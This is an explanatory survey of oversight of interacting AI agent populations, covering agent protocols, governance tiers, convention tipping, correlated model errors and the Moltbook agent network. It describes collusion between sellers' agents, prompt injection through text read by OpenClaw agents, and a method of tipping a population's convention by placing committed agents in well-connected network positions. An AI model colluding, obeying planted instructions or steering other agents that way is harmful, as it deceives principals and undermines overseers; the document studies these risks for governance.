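# Oversight of populations of interacting AI agents

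## What a population of AI agents is, and who can govern it

An AI agent is a language model in a software loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out using the agent's tools (such as a web browser, a company database or a payment account) and returns the result to the model, which then plans the next step. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A population is a group of many agents, often with different principals, whose actions affect one another.

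Agents can affect one another without exchanging messages, for example by editing the same document, bidding in the same auction or picking tools from the same public list. They do so through a shared environment, and whoever runs that environment and sets its rules is its operator. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study prepared for the Australian government, argues that governance has to cover the environment as well as the agents in it. A single agent is hard to supervise, but somebody owns it and can switch it off. A population may have no such owner, and some of the harm it does arises from interactions between agents that no principal is monitoring.

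### How agents of two companies come to meet

Cheng's *WeChat opens the door to phone-based AI agents, on its own terms* describes how WeChat, Tencent's Chinese messaging app, blocked assistants that operated it by reading the screen and simulating taps. Phone makers had promoted these assistants in 2023 and 2024. In December 2025, ByteDance and ZTE previewed a phone assistant that worked across apps in the same way, and many of its users reported that WeChat had logged them out. Tencent said the assistant had triggered its security controls and broken its rules on automated operation.

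In June 2026 Tencent opened another route into WeChat for phone makers' AI assistants, with Honor as the first brand to use it, according to Caixin's *Tencent Opens WeChat to Handset Makers’ AI Assistants* (2026). An Honor user can ask the phone's built-in assistant, Yoyo, to call a friend on WeChat. Yoyo interprets the request and sends an instruction over an encrypted channel to an agent inside WeChat, which places the call in the background and returns the result. Both the user and the app must authorise the action.

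Yoyo's principal here is the phone's owner, and the agent inside WeChat belongs to Tencent. WeChat is the shared environment, and Tencent operates it. The interaction is minimal, with one instruction, one result and no bargaining. But Tencent can refuse any request that comes through the channel, which puts it in a good position to stop misuse. Tencent was also developing its own agent to carry out tasks inside WeChat, according to a Financial Times story that Cheng cites, so it may soon compete with the agents whose requests it can refuse.

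To work together, agents from different companies need a protocol, a common technical format for finding and messaging each other, using tools or paying. The two most important are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. Anthropic created MCP and compares it to a USB-C port, which replaces a special cable for each device with one standard plug. Google launched A2A in April 2025. The WeChat link runs over A2A, according to *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), an announcement from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts the protocol.

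*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives an example that uses both MCP and A2A. A restaurant manager's agent that urgently needs an ingredient reads the restaurant's own inventory system through MCP, then asks suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times through A2A. A supplier's agent may offer a substitute if the item has run out. (Separate protocols handle the checkout and the payment.) An inventory system returns data in a format that its description fixes in advance, whereas a supplier's agent can negotiate, ask for more information and decide for itself how to do the job.

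An A2A exchange begins with an agent card, a file that an agent's owner publishes at a fixed web address. It lists what the agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in. Another agent reads the card and sends a message. A quick question may get a direct reply, while longer work becomes a task with its own identifier. The task moves from submitted to working, may pause for further input or authorisation, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The agent doing the task returns any output as an artifact, such as a document or a quotation.

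A2A leaves out information that matters for supervision. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the protocol keeps each agent's tools, memory, model and internal plan hidden from the other. Companies would be unlikely to connect their agents otherwise, since few want to show a supplier how their purchasing works. But someone watching the link sees only the card, the messages and the state of the task, and has to guess why the agents acted as they did. Schifter (2026), in *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, reports that at Eon, a cloud data company that would still choose A2A again, the protocol carried neither the identity of the person behind a request nor enough about an answer's origins for a second person to check it.

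### Who can see, who can act

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three governance tiers, according to the least amount of common authority that binds any two interacting agents.

| Governance tier | Who can see | Who can act | What trust rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | That organisation, across the whole system | That organisation, on any agent | Provenance: it knows where each agent comes from |
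| Federated: several organisations accept a common framework | Each sees its own agents; shared logs, where they exist, show what passes between them | Each acts on its own agents; the participants together, or a mediating operator, act on what passes between them | Mediation: the framework binds everyone in it |
| Open: no central authority | Each sees its own agent and whatever the other side reveals | Each acts on its own agent; anything wider takes collective action | Verification, or there is no trust |

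The definition sets the tier by the weakest bond, so one outsider can change it. A company with a customer-service agent may govern the whole system until a customer sends their own agent to argue about a refund. The company is then dealing with software that it neither chose nor controls. The WeChat arrangement looks federated, with Tencent as the mediating operator, because Tencent sets the terms and the phone makers accept them.

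The top row of the table makes oversight by a single organisation look slightly easier than it is. The organisation has the authority to see everything, but the records are scattered across many agents, and agents work faster than people can read. Under federated governance, each company's logs normally stop at its own boundary, and a company cannot undo a deal alone once its agent has committed to it across that boundary. In open environments, nobody has the authority to issue identities to all agents or to halt them. Oversight there depends on participants voluntarily adopting common standards and building the registries and reputation systems to go with them. Reid and colleagues judge that infrastructure to be largely immature.

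Their framework sets market failures aside and treats a platform that introduces its own agents as one more participant. That is a fair limit for a study of safety, but it leaves a gap in cases like WeChat. An operator that competes with the agents it admits can have reasons unrelated to safety for refusing them, and the three tiers give an outsider no way to tell whether a refusal is about safety.

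### Oversight and control

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes oversight from control, terms that people often use as synonyms. Confusing them makes it easy to count a dashboard as a safeguard when nobody watching it can stop anything. Control is part of running the system and takes place before or during operation. Examples are a spending limit enforced by software and a requirement that a person approve each payment. Oversight is either a matter of policy and governance or comes after the event, as with audits, incident reports, liability and appeals. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight mostly finds them, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. An alarm that flags strange behaviour is oversight and the shutdown that follows is control, so oversight can prevent harm only if it can trigger some form of control.

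The distinction between control and oversight is not always sharp. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an inspector at the end of an automated production line. The inspection is a control if the inspector counts as part of the line, and oversight otherwise. Management decides which it is, and should record the decision. When agents belong to several companies, there may be no management able to decide. Tencent's authorisation check is a control from Tencent's side, but the phone maker has no matching control over the agent inside WeChat.

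Reid and colleagues define oversight by its purpose, which is to keep agents' activity visible and intelligible enough for the responsible people to intervene. Intervention means slowing, stopping, isolating, penalising or redirecting the agents. Control requires either limits defined in advance or a human who can judge in real time, and oversight requires a person who understands the system well enough to recognise a failure. All of these conditions are harder to meet in a population, because its members come and go, adapt to each other and keep their workings private.

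### Why inspecting each agent is not enough

Oversight is difficult partly because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. Among n agents there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so ten agents make 45 pairs and 1,000 agents make 499,500. A reviewer who spent one minute on each pair would need 45 minutes for the ten agents and 8,325 hours, or about four years of 40-hour weeks, for the thousand. In practice most pairs never interact, so the formula overstates how much direct interaction there is. It also leaves out indirect effects, such as one bad entry in a shared list of tools reaching every agent that reads the list, even if no two of them are in contact.

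More reviewers would help with the volume, but not with failures where no single agent is at fault. Reid and colleagues illustrate the milder form of this problem with an invented case. A contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney and a hotel near the venue, without mentioning a departure airport or class of travel. The chatbot passes the request accurately to a booking agent. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as is usually the case, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. One could blame the booking agent for guessing, but it would be easier to have the chatbot send requests through a form with required fields, so that the booking agent stops and asks for missing details.

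Other failures can't be traced to a fault in any single agent. Suppose a thousand companies each tell their purchasing agent to switch suppliers at the first sign of a shortage. Every instruction is prudent, and every agent follows it correctly. One late delivery then sends all of them to the same second supplier within minutes, and the rush creates the shortage each was trying to avoid. An auditor could read all thousand logs and find no errors.

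Testing individual agents is still necessary, but it does not address the whole problem. Reid and colleagues stress that many of the failures they study begin as one agent's mistake, which others then pass on or enlarge. They also cite a study by Cemri and colleagues in which roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents and the rest from other causes.

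Nor does it help enough to make every agent perfectly loyal. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that agents aligned with different people will still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge. They divide failures according to what the agents want and what the system is for:

- Miscoordination: the agents have the same goal and still fail to cooperate. Two robots of one warehouse block each other in an aisle.
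- Conflict: the agents have different goals and fail to cooperate. Two companies' agents hold out for better terms until a deal that suited both has lapsed.
- Collusion: the agents cooperate where they should be competing, as when sellers' agents keep prices high.

The division is useful because a remedy for one problem can worsen another. Miscoordinating agents usually need a better way to communicate, but the same channel may help other agents collude. The division also shows that nobody can classify a behaviour without knowing its context. Two agents that settle on a common price are doing their job if they belong to a buyer and a supplier, but are colluding if they belong to rival shops.

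Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures, largely regardless of the agents' incentives: private information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising feedback, difficulty making credible commitments, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and new openings for attackers. They concede that in some cases the agents' objectives don't matter and the problem is their incompetence or vulnerability. A hostile instruction that spreads from agent to agent doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories of failure.

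### How far deployment has gone

In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, though already used in financial trading and in advising military commanders. Eighteen months later Reid and colleagues found such groups similarly rare in ordinary business. They consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents. These organisations commonly used agents to help staff with tasks whose output somebody can check, and narrow customer-facing agents under strict guardrails. Many had several agents, but hardly any had set out to connect them, and Reid and colleagues found none that deliberately linked agents across business functions through explicit protocols. Because the sample was selected, these findings are an informed impression rather than a measured rate.

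Coding was the main exception. Commercial coding agents already start worker agents and give them parts of a job to do in parallel. Agents that serve different employees also interact in shared documents, calendars and code, without anyone planning it.

Consumers are the other exception. The best-known product is OpenClaw, free, open-source software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer, calls an outside model such as Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and receives instructions through chat apps such as Signal or Telegram. With access to a person's accounts, it can check in for a flight or work through a company's customer-service system. By 2 March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site where users star projects they like. Moltbook, a social network for such agents, opened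 in January 2026.

OpenClaw's broad access makes it useful but also risky, because text that the agent reads can contain instructions planted by a stranger. In March 2026 the Chinese authorities restricted its use on office computers in state-run enterprises and government agencies. Version 2.0, from August 2026, is easier to install, but users still have to turn on the sandbox themselves (an isolated area for running untrusted code). Private users install OpenClaw without the risk review that a company would normally carry out, and Reid and colleagues note that consumers' agents are beginning to appear as "users" of companies' services. Populations of agents can therefore form without any company having decided to build one.

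Newer evidence points to more deliberate use. A week after the Australian study appeared, the Agentic AI Foundation listed A2A systems in production in supply chains, finance and mobile phones. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps. Google Cloud describes agents of Tyson Foods and Gordon Food Service, two American food companies, that share product data and sales leads. The protocols themselves have spread quickly:

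- MCP's developer kits passed 400 million downloads a month, four times the figure at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).
- A2A went from more than 50 supporting organisations in April 2025 to more than 150 a year later, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026).
- The Agentic AI Foundation grew from fewer than 40 members in December 2025 to more than 250, as reported in Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

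All of this evidence comes from organisations with a stake in the protocols, and none of it shows how many agents are in use. Downloads are only copies of a developer kit, and an organisation can support a protocol without having connected any agents. The named cases are more persuasive than the totals. They need not contradict the Australian finding, since phone platforms and software companies have started to link agents on purpose, while the typical insurer or bank has not.

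Indirect contact may be growing faster than either. Reid and colleagues cite work from the UK AI Security Institute on MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. The share of servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later, and coding agents had written most of the servers with those signs. An agent that never exchanges messages with other agents may still use tools that they wrote.

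## How agents settle on shared conventions and shared errors

A convention is a choice that agents make mainly because others make it. When two companies' agents exchange invoices, they have to write dates the same way, but it matters little which format they use. If each agent copies the agents it deals with, a whole population can end up with a convention that nobody chose or imposed. The same process can lock in a bad convention. Agents that run on the same model can also make the same mistake without copying anyone.

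### How copying turns into a convention

Suppose agents choose between two options, A and B, and a share m of them currently uses A. A response function f(m) gives the chance that an agent picks A when it sees that share. One simple example is

f(m) = m² / (m² + (1 − m)²)

If the population is large and every agent chooses again each round, the share using A in the next round is f(m). An agent with this response picks the majority option more often than that option's current share. When 55% use A, for example, it picks A about 60% of the time. This enlarges the majority, and the same effect enlarges it again in the next round.

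| Share using A at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 60% | 69% | 83% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | 40% | 31% | 17% | 4% |

The exaggeration is essential because if each agent copied one other agent at random, f(m) would equal m, and a share of 55% would stay at 55% apart from chance fluctuations.

A fixed point is a share that stays the same from one round to the next, so that f(m) = m. Here f has three fixed points, at 0, ½ and 1. A fixed point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance, which happens here when the slope of f is below 1. At ½ the slope is 2, so a small lead roughly doubles each round and the even split is unstable. At 0 and 1 the slope is 0, so a few dissenters soon rejoin the rest.

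De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured such curves in real models. They gave each of 50 agents one of two opposed opinions, showed one agent at a time what all the others supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the answers fitted one S-shaped curve:

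P = ½ [1 + tanh(β(M + h))]

P is the chance that an agent supports the first opinion, and M is that opinion's lead as a fraction of the population, from −1 to 1. h is the model's own bias, and β is the strength of conformity. β is also the steepest slope of the curve when P is plotted against the share of supporters, as in the example above. The population has a single resting point when β is at or below 1, and two stable ones when β is above 1 and the bias is small enough. In the second case, a large initial majority can hold the group at the opinion its members would otherwise reject.

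More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in this two-outcome region for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% did for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues call the outcome that goes against the bias "collective misalignment". The term is strong for what they measured, because the pairs include cats versus dogs and a group counts as misaligned whenever it settles against its own leaning, whether that leaning is good or bad.

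### The naming game

Agents can also reach agreement without seeing what the whole group does. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) showed this with a naming game, a standard experiment on how conventions form. Each group had 24 agents, all using the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed both players' choices and payoffs from its last five encounters but did not mention a wider population, so agents had no reason to seek general agreement.

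The groups still settled on one letter. Those running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 did so by round 15, and those running the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents converged at a similar speed.

Groups of agents sometimes favored one letter even though the rules did not. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents with empty memories picked M 5,079 times out of 10,000, which is consistent with a coin toss. Yet all 40 groups of these agents settled on M. Groups of Claude agents chose one letter in 26 of 40 runs, which is weaker evidence because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve.

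The bias came from how agents reacted to their history. A Llama 3.1 agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M in 85% of cases. One that had tried Q and then M, and also failed both times, went back to Q in only 45%. Testing single agents can therefore reveal a collective bias only if the tester gives them the histories that arise in a group, rather than an empty memory.

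In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded each model's choice probabilities for every possible memory and used these to simulate much larger groups. Interaction sometimes strengthened a model's initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. For the pair "straight" and "gay", single Llama agents leaned towards "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

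The outcome was also more predictable in larger groups. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same convention, but that size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A company that tests a few dozen agents may see outcomes that look random, then deploy thousands of agents whose choice is predetermined.

### How many stubborn agents it takes

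A committed agent uses the same option whatever the others do. Return to the first response function and suppose that everyone uses B until a share c of the population commits to A. The total share using A then settles where

m = c + (1 − c) f(m)

If 15% of agents are committed to A, they win over a few others, but the share using A settles at 20% and the existing convention holds. Above about 17% committed, that equilibrium disappears and the whole population moves to A. Someone monitoring the share using A would see little warning, because almost all of the change comes when the last few committed agents are added.

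Flint Ashery and colleagues looked for this threshold in groups that had already agreed on a letter. A model's "preferred" letter is the one that groups of that model tend to choose when they start afresh.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn the preferred letter | Committed agents needed to overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
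| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the letter without any pressure, and 67% is a majority. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was 25%. The spread between models matters more than any single number because each figure comes from only ten runs or, for Llama 3, three runs with a shorter memory.

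A convention can also stay overturned after the agents that overturned it have left. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones and later removed them, and the ordinary agents kept the new opinion. An investigator who arrived after the removal would find only ordinary agents following a majority. On renewable energy, the model's bias was too strong for the group to have a second stable opinion, and even 225 stubborn agents shifted the group only while they were present.

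### Predicting a network from one agent

Most of these experiments let any agent meet any other, but in practice some agents have far more contacts than others. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) found that this changes how many committed agents an attacker needs. The study simulated networks of 10,000 agents from the recorded choices of four models. On the most unequal network, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random and 35% when they held the least-connected ones. Such an attack needs only committed agents in well-connected positions, not a hostile instruction that spreads from agent to agent. Moltbook has such positions because its pattern of interaction is highly hierarchical.

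Randomly placed committed agents tipped networks of GPT-4o or Phi-4 agents more easily than they tipped fully mixed populations, so a test in which every agent meets every other can make a system look safer than it is. Llama groups defending their preferred word were instead harder to tip on networks. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and words that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

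These simulations assume that an agent responds to its contacts the same way wherever it sits in the network. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested that assumption on networks of 1,000 agents running Mistral 7B, a small open model. A few agents started by sharing a political post. Each of the others learned that m of the k accounts it followed had shared the post, then decided whether to share it too. An agent that declined had to decide again whenever m rose, and sharing was permanent.

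To measure how a single agent responds, the study put the same question to the model 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts (up to 155) and number of those contacts who had shared the post. That took about two million queries per post. The answers depended on the number of contacts as well as on the proportion who had shared the post. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared it, an agent did so at most 1% of the time, but when 20 of 100 had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Content mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared "Everybody should have the right to own a gun", the agent also shared it in 82% of cases, compared with at most 23% for each of the other three posts.

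The next step was to turn single decisions into a prediction. An agent that ends up with m sharing contacts has had m chances to share, so the probability that it has done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

Three independent chances of 20% each, for instance, give a 49% chance that at least one succeeds. Baumann and Starnini put F into an existing theory of how cascades spread through networks to predict the final number of sharers without running any agents. The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the fraction of initial sharers above which a post reached most of the network. On the network with the most unequal numbers of contacts, this threshold was between about 6% and 15%, depending on the post.

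They then averaged the response over agents with different numbers of contacts, as if only the fraction mattered. On the same network, the theory now predicted that a post would take off from almost no initial sharers. The error was zero when all agents had the same number of contacts and grew as the numbers became more unequal. Using a response measured in one large group gave even larger errors in nearly every case. This fits with what *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found: a majority's influence depends on group size, and agents running a given model stop coordinating beyond a critical size.

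The agents had no memory and saw only the post, m and k, so a complete table of responses describes them fully, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. This makes the successful prediction less surprising. The failure of the averaged response is more informative, because it shows how easily a tester can leave out something that matters. It also shows why the operator matters, since the operator usually knows who is connected to whom and decides whether agents see a count, a percentage or nothing at all. Baumann and Starnini point out that this display choice changes how the agents respond.

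### Why a thousand agents can count as five

A monoculture is a population whose agents rely on the same model, or on models similar enough to make the same mistakes. The harm is easiest to see when people use many agents to check one another. Averaging n independent judgments divides the variance of the error by n. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, the benefit shrinks, and the n judgments are worth only

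n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, ten agents count as 3.6 and 1,000 agents count as 1,000/200.8, or about five. The value can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is exactly five, so a million agents would add almost nothing.

Measured correlations are often higher than 0.2. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on the answers to factual questions. Their errors correlated at 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and going from five agents to 40 did not improve accuracy. Across different model families the correlation was 0.40. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers that people or other raters prefer, accounted for part of the correlation. In two versions of one model, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 and from 0.47 to 0.75.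 The questions were about popular misconceptions, which may have inflated all these figures.

Models from different companies can still make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The mean correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Agreement among nine AI reviewers is therefore only modest evidence that they are right.

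Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns against judging a system's diversity by how many providers its models come from.

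Some reported correlations between models' errors are inflated by the way error is calculated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. But it subtracts the same outcome from each model's forecast, and that alone creates correlation. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have an error correlation of 1.

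Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object more broadly that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty in the same multiple-choice data, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. However, they could only infer which questions were hard from which ones models got wrong, so a shared blind spot could be counted as difficulty. OpenAI's models appeared uncorrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but correlated when the analysis included other companies' models.

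Their objection matters more for choosing a remedy than for assessing the risk. If nine AI reviewers all miss the same fraud, the harm to the victim is the same whether the case was hard or the models were alike. But the cause matters to someone deciding whether to buy a tenth model from another company, because that would help with a shared blind spot but not with a case that defeats every model.

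### How far the games carry over

The agents in these games had no tools, little or no memory and no principals with interests of their own. Each group ran on a single model, and many of the models date from 2024 or earlier. The exact thresholds are therefore unlikely to hold for a marketplace in which thousands of companies' agents bargain. But wherever agents follow a majority strongly enough, a population can have two stable states and a tipping point between them.

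Tools could weaken the effect or hide it. A purchasing agent that can check a supplier's stock has less need to watch what other buyers do. If all the agents check the same faulty database, though, they will make the same error without imitating each other.

Memory makes prediction harder because an agent's later decisions then depend on its earlier ones, so the simple product for F no longer works. Baumann and Starnini suggest measuring a separate response for each persona and, if necessary, for each history. Even without those refinements, the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts.

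Principals can create committed agents without meaning any harm, as when a company tells its agent to insist on the company's own contract terms. If many large buyers do this, their terms could become standard even if most sellers would have preferred others. None of these experiments tests such a case.

A population of agents may reach the same outcome as people by a different process. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, paired 800 agents running Llama 3.3 70B in a game that 764 people had already played. Each player chose how far to go for food, with larger rewards and a greater risk of attack further out, and the pair went to the midpoint of the two choices. In both groups, cautious and bold partners moved towards each other. But people adjusted to their partner's latest move, and the agents showed no detectable sign of doing so. The cautious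 agent in a pair also changed its choices more than the bold one, the reverse of what happened among people.

An audit of only the pairs' final state would have missed this, so Okada and colleagues recommend checking behaviour trial by trial. Asking the agents would not have helped much either, because how they divided credit and blame with their partners had little to do with how far they had compromised.

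## What agents did in open shared environments

In laboratory games, researchers choose the models, the prompts and what each agent can see. On the open internet, nobody controls all of these, and it may be unclear whether an agent or a person decided to write a given message. That doubt affects most findings from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, which has produced the largest public record of a population of interacting agents.

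### Moltbook from launch to sale

Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook on 28 January 2026. He said he wrote none of its code and instead told an AI assistant what to build. The site works like Reddit, with posts, threaded comments, votes and topic communities called submolts. To join, an owner set up an agent, usually with OpenClaw, and confirmed ownership by posting on X. The agent's software then prompted it at intervals to read the feed and decide whether to post, comment or vote. Under the site's rules, people could only watch.

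More than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within 72 hours, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). Some posts debated whether agents are conscious, and others announced a religion named Crustafarianism or declared humanity obsolete. Screenshots spread widely, and Elon Musk wrote of "the very early stages of the singularity".

On 31 January the news site 404 Media reported that anyone could take control of any agent on Moltbook through an unsecured database. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found that a key in the site's public code gave full access to 1.5 million login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and agents' private messages. The data also showed that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, reset every agent's credentials and reopened on 3 February. Nobody can be sure that posts from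 before the shutdown came from the agents named on them.

At first the site had no way to check that a poster was an agent. Later in February it added a test meant to keep humans out, a lobster-themed maths puzzle in garbled text with a time limit too short for most people. But a person can pass it with a script that sends the puzzle to a language model. Passing therefore shows that the poster has access to a model, but not who decided what to post.

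Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and moved its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. The site is still running, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found that the number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell by more than 90%. By early October agents were publishing roughly 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen agents a day were taking part for the first time.

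### How far it resembled a human forum

De Marzo and colleagues collected over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, up to 6 October 2026. They excluded the 0.8% of posts that spam bots had flooded, which held about half of all stored comments.

The rest followed several patterns familiar from human forums. A few posts and communities drew most of the activity. The percentage growth in a post's comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age, as earlier research had found on Twitter. But discussions were shallow. The deepest reply chain in a discussion typically had three levels, and larger discussions had more direct replies but not longer chains.

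Votes behaved differently. If n is the number of comments on a post, its average number of upvotes grew in proportion to

n^0.79

A post with ten times as many comments thus had about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit it would have about ten times as many. A general reluctance to upvote cannot explain this, because if agents voted half as often on every post, ten times the comments would still bring ten times the upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues don't know the cause, but they ruled out downvotes (only 0.31% of votes), the author's standing, contentious content and the possibility that votes stop arriving before comments do.

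The similarities are weaker evidence of human-like social life than they may seem, because simple processes can concentrate attention on a few posts. If agents reply to whatever is at the top of the feed, and each reply moves a post back to the top, some posts will become very popular even though no agent prefers them.

### Who decided what to post

Li tried to use the timing of posts to tell whether agents were acting on their own or on a person's prompt. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person may prompt one at any time. Li measured unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.4.

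Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in 14 days, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and the rest were in between.

*Autoreflection* (2026) accepts that steady posting around the clock reveals automation, but argues that uneven posting doesn't prove a human author. An agent may post unevenly because it responds to a mention, retries after an error, skips a turn or stops when its owner closes the laptop. Steady posting also doesn't show that the agent chose what to post, since its owner can tell it to promote a cryptocurrency every time it runs.

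Li checked the method mainly against the shutdown, but gives two conflicting explanations of what happened afterward. In one passage, Li writes that irregular accounts came back first because people had to log their agents in again. In another, Li writes that scheduled agents came back first because they didn't need anyone to do this. The second explanation is hard to accept because Moltbook had reset every agent's credentials. The safest conclusion is that about 15% of these accounts ran on a schedule, and that timing alone can't show who was behind the others.

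Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had drawn press attention, and compared how common each theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Posting rhythm of the account that started it | Fall in the theme's share after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 60% |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 65% |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 60% |
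| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 86% |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 75% |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 35% |

Li concludes that people were behind the first four. None of the six themes started with a clearly autonomous account, which is a good reason to distrust the headlines. The declines are much weaker evidence, because every theme declined. Even "my human", a phrase from the site's instructions to agents, declined more than the religion did. Fading novelty would produce the same pattern. Li also treats the sophistication of the first consciousness post as a sign of human writing, but language models easily produce such text.

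This removes the evidence that agents invented Crustafarianism, though it doesn't prove that people did. To call the religion emergent, we would need evidence that agents took it up without instructions from their owners and kept it going. At its height before the shutdown, it accounted for only about 0.5% of posts. Claims that agents were plotting have a further problem, because models are trained on a great deal of science fiction about machines that rebel. An agent may write a manifesto without any prompting and never act on it.

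Apparent popularity was just as unreliable. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial sample and posted nearly all of theirs on 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, so Li infers that a single operator ran all four. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so a filter for repetitive text could have missed them. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports another account that published 6,384 posts in 15 days, about 425 a day.

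### Whether the agents influenced one another

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents on Moltbook changed in response to each other. They compared each post an agent commented on with the agent's own 20 posts before the comment and 20 posts after it. If the exchange had influenced the agent, its later posts should have been closer in meaning to that post than its earlier ones. On average they were no closer, and the result was much the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day.

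Votes had no visible effect either. An agent's next ten posts did not become more like those of its previous ten that had scored well, or less like those that had scored badly. Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking for recommendations of influential accounts or notable posts. Thirty received no comments, and only one drew valid recommendations. The researchers call the pattern "interaction without influence".

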